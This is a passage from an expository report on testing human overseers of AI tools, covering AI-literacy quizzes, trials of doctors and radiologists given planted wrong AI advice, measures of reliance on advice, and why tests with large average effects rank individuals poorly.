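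A different group, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), found a similar result in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a knowledge test based on classroom situations. In one question, teachers choose which task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new costumes for a video-game character. The test had a reliability of 0.86, but the 12 correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test were only 0.07 to 0.24.

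When Zhang and colleagues grouped the teachers by their pattern of scores, 75 of the 186 who had studied AI literacy before fell into a cluster of mild overestimators, who rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. No such cluster appeared among the 102 who had not studied it. Courses may raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to take courses, and the study can't show which. Either way, a hospital should not treat a radiologist's confidence after a training day as a sign that the training worked.

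### Why a good quiz score can mislead

In one GLAT question, students read an AI's summary of a research paper. The summary says that children with more screen time have shorter attention spans. Students must choose what to do next, and the right answer is to check the summary against the original paper. In a pilot with 200 students, 72% chose that answer.

Such a question tests whether people know that they should check, but it also tells them there is a decision to make and lists checking among the options. At work, nothing distinguishes this summary from the forty others that day. Checking takes ten minutes, while skipping the check takes one click, and the previous thirty checks may have found nothing wrong. A person can choose the right answer in the quiz every time and still never open the original paper. Training does not necessarily solve this problem either, since the AI-trained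 doctors still followed wrong advice.

A quiz also doesn't test whether someone can find an error. An overseer has to spot the one bad reading in a long run of good ones, while tired, interrupted or behind schedule. A radiologist needs to know that CT tools sometimes mistake calcium for blood, but that knowledge is a small part of the skill. She also has to recognise the calcium deposit on the scan in front of her and trust her own eyes over a probability score of 97%. In Messick's terms, a quiz underrepresents the construct, and adding more questions of the same kind does not fix this.

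Some questions instead measure knowledge the job does not require. Zhang and colleagues object that GLAT asks about tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, and about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. A teacher who gets these questions wrong may simply not know the jargon. Similarly, a nurse who has never heard of a token could still be very good at spotting a wrong dose.

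Questions about AI also go out of date unusually fast. The Hornberger test included one based on the idea that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Bogart and colleagues also dropped a question whose answer was that people can expose an AI by making an ironic remark, because modern AI understands irony quite well. *Items in the AICOS Long Version* still has a question based on this idea, and its other options are writing in dialect, making typing errors and asking a difficult factual question. None of these would expose a current chatbot, so someone who knows the technology well has to guess what the question writers believed. GLAT has a similar question, whose marked answer is that a language model cannot summarise financial markets in real time because its data may be outdated,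 but many chatbots now search the web.

An outdated question can mislead trainees as well as lower their scores. Another AICOS question describes hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, as "nonsensical or grammatically incorrect words or sentences". But the hallucinations most likely to get past an overseer are fluent and plausible, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. A trainee who learned the AICOS definition would be looking for garbled text instead.

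### The case for knowledge tests

In the GLAT pilot, 28% of students did not choose the option to check the summary against the original paper. Only 27% knew that a language model generates text by predicting the next word. A quiz reveals such gaps quickly, and an overseer who has them is unlikely to make up for them on a busy shift. Jin and colleagues found that GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average, which makes it suitable for finding these gaps but much less useful for telling a good candidate from an excellent one.

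Quizzes also take little time for the reliability they provide. The median participant needed 22 minutes for the 51 AICOS questions, while candidates in the earlier illustration of clinical stations needed about four hours of testing to reach similar reliability. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* adds that short tests use fewer resources and may increase participation. Because a quiz can cover fifty topics in the time a simulation covers one or two, it may also be the only practical way to check rare but important knowledge, such as which patients the manufacturer has excluded.

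Some evidence links quiz scores to how well people perform with AI. Jin and colleagues had 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and other healthcare fields interpret charts about nurses' teamwork, first alone and then, with new data, with help from a chatbot. They used four measures to predict students' scores with the chatbot: GLAT, a self-rating, a chart-reading test and their scores without the chatbot. With the other measures held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task with the chatbot (*p* = 0.040). The self-rating was not a significant predictor and, if anything, was negatively related to performance.

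This is better evidence than a correlation between two quizzes, but the effect is small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, and GLAT explained only about 4% of the variation in scores beyond the other three measures. Ability to read charts mattered more. The task also gave the students little chance to show oversight. The researchers had designed the chatbot to reduce errors, and the scores measured how well students understood the charts, not whether they rejected wrong advice, so a student who believed everything the chatbot wrote might have done very well.

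The strongest argument for written questions comes from the Canadian doctors' examination, in which a written test focused on harmful mistakes predicted later complaints. Bogart and colleagues may therefore be right to prefer scenarios to definitions, though a sample of ten trainees is too small to prove it. For the CT tool, a comparable question would show the radiologist a scan blurred by movement and the tool's reading of "no bleed", then ask her to write what she would do, without a list of options.

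### What an employer can use a quiz for

A hospital can reasonably quiz radiologists before training, to decide what to teach, and afterwards, to check that they have learned the facts. It can also require them to pass a quiz before they take a longer simulation with planted errors, so that it doesn't use an hour of testing to discover that someone misreads the tool's probability score. The questions should focus more on the tool they will use, its known weaknesses and the local procedure for reporting faults than on AI in general.

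A pass should not count as evidence that she can catch the tool's mistakes, and a high score should not make up for a poor result in the simulation. A pass also would not establish the "necessary competence" that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires of overseers. None of the studies of AICOS, GLAT or the Navy tests compared scores with how many wrong outputs people caught and how many correct ones they left alone, so there is no basis yet for a cut score that means "safe to oversee".

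Whoever runs the quiz must also supervise it, because a chatbot could answer most of the questions. Markus and colleagues had their online participants promise not to look anything up, and used software to record when they left the page. Someone must also review the questions regularly. Verí recommends concentrating on durable principles where possible and keeping a versioned record of changes to questions about particular tools. For the CT tool, the natural time for a review is each software update, which may change the right answers to questions about the tool's weaknesses.

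## Two trials of doctors advised by language models: telling automation bias from ordinary error

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which doctors in Pakistan had to reject wrong answers from an AI while working on cases. None of the AI-literacy quizzes required this. The trial later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*.

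All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 got unaltered recommendations. In a registry entry (Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*), the researchers described the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and expected trained doctors to be able to identify them.

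The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave credit for much more than the final diagnosis. For each vignette, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
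|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages combine the three vignettes with errors and the three without. If the errors did not affect the clean vignettes, the whole loss came from the faulty ones, where doctors lost about 28 points. On the same assumption, the unadjusted figures imply that doctors still got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the faulty vignettes. The assumption could be wrong, because a doctor who catches one error may start to distrust the good recommendations too, and part of the loss would then come from the clean vignettes.

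Some doctors probably never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost no points, the loss among those who consulted it would be about 40 points.

### Lost help and misdirection

The researchers planned to treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap has two possible causes. The control group received good advice on all six vignettes, so the other group may have scored lower partly because it lacked that help on three of them. Wrong advice may also have led doctors away from diagnoses they would have reached by themselves. Only the second effect is automation bias, and the trial could not separate the two because it had no baseline of doctors working without advice.

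Suppose the doctors scored 85% with good advice and 57% with faulty advice on the same vignettes, in line with the estimate above. The explanation then depends entirely on the missing number:

| Score with no advice (invented) | Lost help | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 points | 28 points |
| 70% | 15 points | 13 points |
| 57% | 28 points | 0 points |

If the unaided score were below 57%, the faulty advice would have helped. This is possible because a recommendation with the wrong main diagnosis can still include useful alternatives or sensible next steps.

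An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include an unaided group. Among 58 AI-trained doctors, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the doctors in the later trial would also have scored about 43% without AI, losing good advice could explain the entire gap. The comparison is loose, because doctors with good AI advice scored 71% in the earlier trial and 85% in the later one, so the cases, the doctors or the help must have differed. Still, the earlier result makes it unsafe to attribute all 28 points to automation bias.

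The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much, if at all, the training reduced the doctors' susceptibility to faulty advice. Researchers would have to give good and faulty advice to both trained and untrained doctors and compare the two gaps. That trial would have to be fairly large, because the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such gaps would have a margin of about 8 points.

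A difference between groups also does not provide a score for any one doctor. A doctor who got all three faulty vignettes wrong may have trusted ChatGPT too much, or may know little about those three diseases.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

Wrong information from a human colleague can mislead doctors too, so a drop in accuracy after bad advice may have nothing to do with automation.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether the source of the advice matters. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. All the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

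Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. A hospital should therefore be wary of assuming that a radiologist who sounds sceptical about AI will resist its mistakes.

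The experiment suggests that doctors tend to defer to advice in general, not AI in particular, though it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two labels. It also held the timing of advice constant. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, whereas an AI's suggestion may be there before they start. A doctor who trusts both equally could therefore still be misled by the AI more often.

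The reason a doctor defers to wrong advice matters more for training than for certification. If a hospital wants to know only whether a radiologist will stop wrong readings from reaching patients, it doesn't need to know whether she would also have deferred to a senior colleague. But if she defers to everyone, a course on the weaknesses of AI may do little for her, and practice in defending her own reading might help more.

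The 2021 experiment also shows how hard it is to identify the susceptible doctors. About 28% of the radiologists got both wrong-advice cases wrong, and another 28% got both right. Chance alone could explain most of this apparent difference between radiologists. If each of them had the same 50% chance of being misled on each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right.

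### The conditions a trial would need

A trial would need at least four conditions to separate automation bias from both the loss of help and deference to any adviser. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Right advice from an AI | 85% |
| Wrong advice from an AI | 57% |
| The same wrong advice, attributed to a colleague | 60% |

Good advice adds 15 points, and wrong advice from the AI takes away 13. All 13 points count as automation bias by the usual definition, because the doctors followed an automated system's wrong advice. But they would have lost 10 of those points if a colleague had given the same wrong advice, so only 3 are specific to the AI.

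The colleague's advice must match the AI's in wording, length and apparent confidence, or the comparison will also measure the effect of style. The researchers should also include some correct advice from the colleague, since participants could otherwise learn that the colleague is always wrong.

No doctor can diagnose the same case afresh four times, so different doctors have to see each case under different conditions. With four sets of matched cases, for example, one doctor would see set A without advice while another saw it with the AI's wrong advice. This works well for estimating group averages, but the comparison for a single doctor depends on how well the sets match and on whether she knows more about the diseases in one of them.

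### Why uniform scepticism costs accuracy

Teaching doctors to doubt all AI advice would not solve the problem, because they would reject good advice too. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so those doctors would probably have done better by following it more. Training them to ignore it would have lowered their scores toward the 42.6% that their unaided colleagues scored.

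The team has since tried to improve doctors' judgement about when to trust the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors each diagnosed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors, and this time both groups saw them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating supplied by three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

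This is useful evidence about the display but weaker evidence about the doctors. A doctor who rejects a recommendation with a red light may have spotted the error or may be following the light, which is a second automated system. To tell these apart, a tester would have to put some green lights on wrong recommendations and some red lights on right ones.

### Two ratios from answers before and after advice

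In a before-and-after design, each doctor answers a case by herself, sees the AI's advice and then keeps or changes her answer. Her first answer is the baseline for that case. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this design. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which she keeps her answer.

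Suppose a doctor answers 100 questions:

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 1 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, also 75%. The advice raised her accuracy from 72% to 85%.

The other 68 questions do not count toward either ratio. If the doctor and the AI gave the same answer and she kept it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues treat the one case where both were wrong and she ended up right as collaboration rather than reliance.

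A doctor can easily raise either ratio if she lets the other fall. If she adopted the advice in 75% of all disagreements, regardless of its merits, she would also have a relative AI reliance of 75%, but her relative self-reliance would be only 25%. The two ratios add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random, so the amount above 100% indicates how well a person tells right advice from wrong. For the doctor in the table, that amount is 50 percentage points.

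By this standard, the original experiment looks less encouraging than Schemmer and colleagues thought. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%, so they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly kept their first answer. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, the rates were a little better, at 39% for right advice and 31% for wrong advice.

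### Forty-six doctors and a model that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two ratios to doctors. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. After answering each question alone, the doctors saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own. The researchers planted no errors, so all of CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes.

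Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors adopted CORA's right advice in 110 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong, a relative AI reliance of 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%). They kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it, a relative self-reliance of 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). They therefore switched in 64% of the cases where they should have and 35% of the cases where they should not have, so they were clearly doing more than switching at random.

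CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors' final answers were wrong in 61 of those. In 44 of the 61, the doctor was already wrong before seeing CORA's answer. In the other 17, the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. A tester who had recorded only the final answers might have blamed the AI for all 61.

The rate of overreliance depends on which cases count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. That gives 61 out of 92 here, or 66%. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which gives 17 out of 48, or 35%. A hospital that compared two published rates without checking the definitions could easily conclude that one group of doctors overrelied on advice nearly twice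 as often as another.

The 35% is closer to automation bias, but the other 44 cases still matter to patients, because nobody catches a mistake that the doctor and the AI both make. The two ratios leave out these cases, so the published results of a test of overseers should include the whole table.

The same counts show what different policies would have achieved:

| Policy | Right answers, of 736 |
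|---|---|
| Ignore CORA every time | 521 (70.8%) |
| What the doctors did | 608 (82.6%) |
| Accept CORA's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |
| Pick the right answer whenever the doctor or CORA had it | 692 (94.0%) |

The doctors would have scored almost five points higher by accepting all of the AI's advice than by using their own judgement. This is another argument against uniform scepticism, but it also means that if an exam uses an AI that is better than the candidates and measures only final accuracy, a candidate can do very well without overseeing anything. The exam has to report results separately for cases where the advice was wrong, and include enough of those cases for the results to be meaningful.

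The ratios are much less useful for comparing individual doctors. There were only 48 opportunities to defend a right answer against wrong advice, or about one per doctor. The opportunities also differ in difficulty. A weak doctor's right first answers will mostly be on easy questions, where wrong advice is easy to dismiss, while a strong doctor also has to defend right answers on hard ones. The strong doctor could therefore have lower relative self-reliance even if she is at least as good at resisting bad advice. Planting the same errors for everyone helps only partly, because each person's first answers still determine which cases count. A tester should also compare candidates on the questions that both first got right.

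### Citations that look supportive

The doctors' behaviour varied greatly with their opinion of the citations.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When at least one citation seemed to support the advice, doctors switched to right advice in 77% of cases and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 65%, a gap of 12 points. When none did, the figures were 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points. Doctors were much more willing to switch when a citation seemed supportive, and if anything less able to tell when switching was a mistake. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, since the two groups had only 23 and 25 cases of wrong advice.

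The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Among questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found at least one citation supportive, and 66% of the time when they did not, so someone who defers to well-supported answers will usually be right. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct. In a test, the share of wrong answers that come with convincing citations should be roughly the same as in the real system. If all of them did, doctors would score badly for a sensible habit, and if none did, the test would miss the most dangerous errors.

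Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the quality of the citations, so these figures don't prove that citations changed anyone's mind. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was unsure of her own answer and already half persuaded by CORA's may have been readier to see support in an ambiguous passage. The researchers propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

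The test conditions probably encouraged more checking than ordinary work would. The doctors had to judge every cited passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A busy doctor may not open the footnotes at all.

### How answering first changes behaviour

In a before-and-after design, a person may change her answer simply because she has thought about the question again, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their trial cannot separate this from CORA's influence. The counts suggest that rethinking had little effect. No doctor switched to the right answer in the 44 decisions where the doctor and CORA were both wrong, and only six switched to a wrong answer in the 473 where both were right. But neither count isolates the effect of rethinking, since agreement discourages people from thinking again and wrong advice may distract them. The proper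 control is a group that answers twice with no advice in between.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) had a similar difficulty. In this study, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, but no group re-ranked the diagnoses unaided, so we can't tell how many of the 26 the chatbot misled. The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. They could apparently tell that the AI had affected their thinking, but not whether it had helped. This is discouraging for any test of awareness that relies on asking people whether an AI has misled them.

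A bigger problem is that writing down an answer may change how a person treats the advice that follows. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI's conclusions differed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases, perhaps because they felt committed to what they had written. The two groups took about the same time, and the order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

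*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. These experiments also varied whether people saw the support before or after making their own judgement. Wrong support affected their judgements, especially when they saw it first.

Most research on appropriate reliance has people answer before they see the advice, which seems to make them more independent. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order, since the two ratios cannot be calculated otherwise. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants rather than people who knew the field or the AI. If a hospital's CT tool displays its reading as soon as the scan opens, a radiologist may show higher relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance in an answer-first test than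 in practice. The test could therefore exaggerate her resistance to bad advice and understate how much good advice helps her.

The hospital could avoid this by making everyone answer before seeing the tool's reading at work too. The test would then match the job, and radiologists might accept fewer wrong readings, but they might also ignore more right ones. If the hospital prefers to show the tool's reading from the start, it should test people that way and get the unaided baseline from matched scans in a separate session. To check whether the order matters, it could also have each radiologist answer first on a random half of the test scans. If they accept about as many planted errors in both halves, the simpler before-and-after test is good enough.

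## Mammograms with planted AI mistakes: from a group effect to one person's score

The doctors in the Pakistani and dermatology trials saw too few wrong recommendations for anyone to score each doctor individually. A tester can plant many more in a test that uses mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer, because a practised reader needs only about half a minute for each one. Experiments with mammograms have found that wrong AI advice has very large effects on average, but they show much less about which readers are good at resisting it.

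### An AI that did not exist

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions appeared to come from an AI system, but no such system existed and the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

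| Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong and almost none when it was correct. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were much more likely than the others to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category, which in clinical practice would mean needless tests for healthy women.

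The radiologists never read the mammograms without advice, so, as in the Pakistani trial, the loss of good advice could explain part of the 60-point gap among the inexperienced. An inexperienced reader working alone might have got many of the 12 wrong anyway, because choosing the exact category is hard. Sánchez (2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

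### A real AI and an unaided round

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nottingham, includes the missing baseline. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong, rather than planting mistakes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

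| Median reader | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share the reader caught | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI flagged: share the reader cleared | 21% | 39% |

Each row has 14 cases, so the typical reader went from catching ten of the cancers the AI missed to five or six. This is better evidence of harm than the Cologne result because the same people had found those cancers without help.

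The false alarms are more puzzling, because readers cleared more healthy women after the AI flagged them, whereas readers who simply followed the AI would have cleared fewer. One possible reason is that the AI marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so some of its alarms were weak. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman on whose images the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read her mammogram without the AI, and only two did with it. They may have found the low scores reassuring or concluded that the unmarked regions were safe, and in either case relying on the AI helped them even though its output counted as wrong.

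Another possibility is that readers became less willing to recall women in general. They recalled fewer women in both rows, by 32 percentage points among the missed cancers and 18 among the false alarms. In signal detection terms, some of the 32-point drop could be a change in the criterion rather than a specific response to the AI's failure to flag the cancer. This is hard to rule out because the AI round always came second. Readers may have been more cautious the first time they took a test in which 40 of the 60 women had cancer.

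### Seven per cent of what?

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 7% among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing.

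Rosbach and colleagues counted only the 38 cases in which an expert was right alone, then saw a wrong AI estimate and gave a wrong answer. This count is as strict as the one Schemmer and colleagues proposed, but Rosbach and colleagues divided it by all 560 AI-assisted answers, including those for which the AI was right and automation bias was impossible.

If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, the experts saw 140 wrong estimates in all, and the 38 mistakes would be 27% of those. If the experts had been right on their own in 100 of those 140 cases, the rate among those 100 would be 38%. The rate also depends on the denominator for the dermatology doctors, who gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases. Those 17 are 35% of the 48 cases but 2% of all 736 decisions the doctors made.

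An experiment in Milan led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane used a narrower denominator. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. The radiologists showed automation bias in 65 of the 180 cases (36%) in which they saw shifted advice first. The rate would be about 11% if the denominator included every case in which the AI's advice came first.

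| Experiment | Mistakes counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Any wrong answer after wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice | 80% |
| Milan, advice shown first | Following the shifted advice | Cases with shifted advice | 36% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right alone, then wrong after wrong advice | All AI-assisted cases | 7% |

Dividing by all cases is particularly misleading for individuals. A gullible pathologist with an excellent AI would get a lower rate than a careful one with a poor AI, because she would see less wrong advice. A test of overseers should divide by only the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

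The pathology figure has a further weakness, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. An expert who said 24% in the first session might have said 27% in the second without any AI, and this variation probably explains some of the 38 reversals. The AI's apparent effect also depends on which outcome is measured. It reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, but of the 67 times that experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong answer only 29 times.

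### Eight errors out of twelve

Suppose a radiologist takes a test like the one in Cologne and catches 8 of the 12 planted errors. Her score is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 86%. She might miss most of the AI's mistakes or catch more than four in five of them. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted errors if she keeps catching two thirds of them. It assumes that one suggestion in five is wrong and that each case takes 30 seconds.

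| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Total cases | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 39% to 86% | 60 | 30 minutes |
| 24 | 16 | 47% to 82% | 120 | 1 hour |
| 48 | 32 | 53% to 78% | 240 | 2 hours |
| 96 | 64 | 57% to 75% | 480 | 4 hours |

If a hospital passes everyone who catches at least 8 of 12 planted errors, a reader whose true catch rate is 50% has a 19% chance of passing, and one whose true catch rate is 80% has a 7% chance of failing. If the hospital plants 48 errors and requires readers to catch at least 32, both risks fall below 2%. That test would take two hours, which is long but still shorter than many clinical examinations.

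The hospital needs even more cases to measure how much the AI misleads her. Suppose she reads 12 matched mammograms without the AI and gets ten right, two more than with it. The AI appears to have lowered her score by 17 percentage points. But both scores are noisy, and a rough 95% interval for the drop runs from −17 to 51 points, so the AI could have made her much less accurate or somewhat more accurate.

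### The reliability paradox

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* why a test with a huge average effect is often bad at ranking people. They gave students seven well-known psychological tasks and repeated them three weeks later. In one of these, the Stroop task, people name the colour a word appears in, and they are slower if the word "red" appears in blue. Almost everyone shows this effect, and every laboratory in one large replication project found it. But the reliability of individual students' scores was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another, and scores on several other tasks were much less reliable.

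An experimenter wants everyone to react in the same way, because differences between people make the average less certain, but an examiner's test cannot be reliable without lasting differences between them. In this invented example, wrong advice lowers the average score by the same amount in two groups of 27 radiologists.

| | Similar radiologists | Varied radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from wrong advice | 30 points | 30 points |
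| Standard deviation of true losses | 3 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation of measurement error | 13 points | 13 points |
| Average loss divided by its standard error | 11.7 | 7.9 |
| Reliability of individual scores | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The similar radiologists provide stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm, but a ranking of them would be almost pure noise.

The Cologne data roughly resemble the left-hand column. Even if all radiologists in a group had the same chance of resisting each wrong suggestion, their scores on 12 suggestions would differ by luck, and the spread from luck alone would be close to what Dratsch and colleagues observed.

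| Radiologists | Observed standard deviation | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 14.0 points | 11.5 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Very experienced | 9.1 points | 14.4 points |

This calculation may miss some real differences within the groups, because the groups were small and because it treats the 12 suggestions as equally hard to resist, which overstates the role of luck. Experience clearly mattered, but a hospital could learn how experienced someone is from their CV, without testing them.

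Subtracting an unaided baseline usually makes a score less reliable. In one of the Hedge experiments, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. Their reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 in the two conditions, but the difference between the conditions had a reliability of only 0.40, despite 240 trials in each. The subtraction removes people's general speed, which differs reliably between them, but leaves the noise from both measurements.

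A radiologist's score with the AI minus her score without it would lose reliability in the same way. If each score has a reliability of 0.7, and the two have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a reliability of 0.4. A hospital that only wants to know how many wrong readings she stops can use her score with the AI, which is more reliable. Measuring how far the AI sways her requires the difference, and many more cases. Hedge and colleagues similarly note that a less reliable difference may still be what a researcher wants to measure.

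### A test that does separate people

The paradox is common but not universal. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that each measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. For AI advice, the closest thing to a test built for individuals is a study from Türkiye, *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026). It gave 780 employees 24 workplace scenarios, such as choosing a supplier. The employees made a decision, saw an AI recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation was wrong in half the scenarios.

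The results are almost the reverse of those in Cologne. Employees made the right final decision in 53% of scenarios with correct advice and about 42% of those with wrong advice, so the average gap was small. But individual totals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.7 scenarios when luck alone would produce about 2.4. Internal consistency was 0.88.

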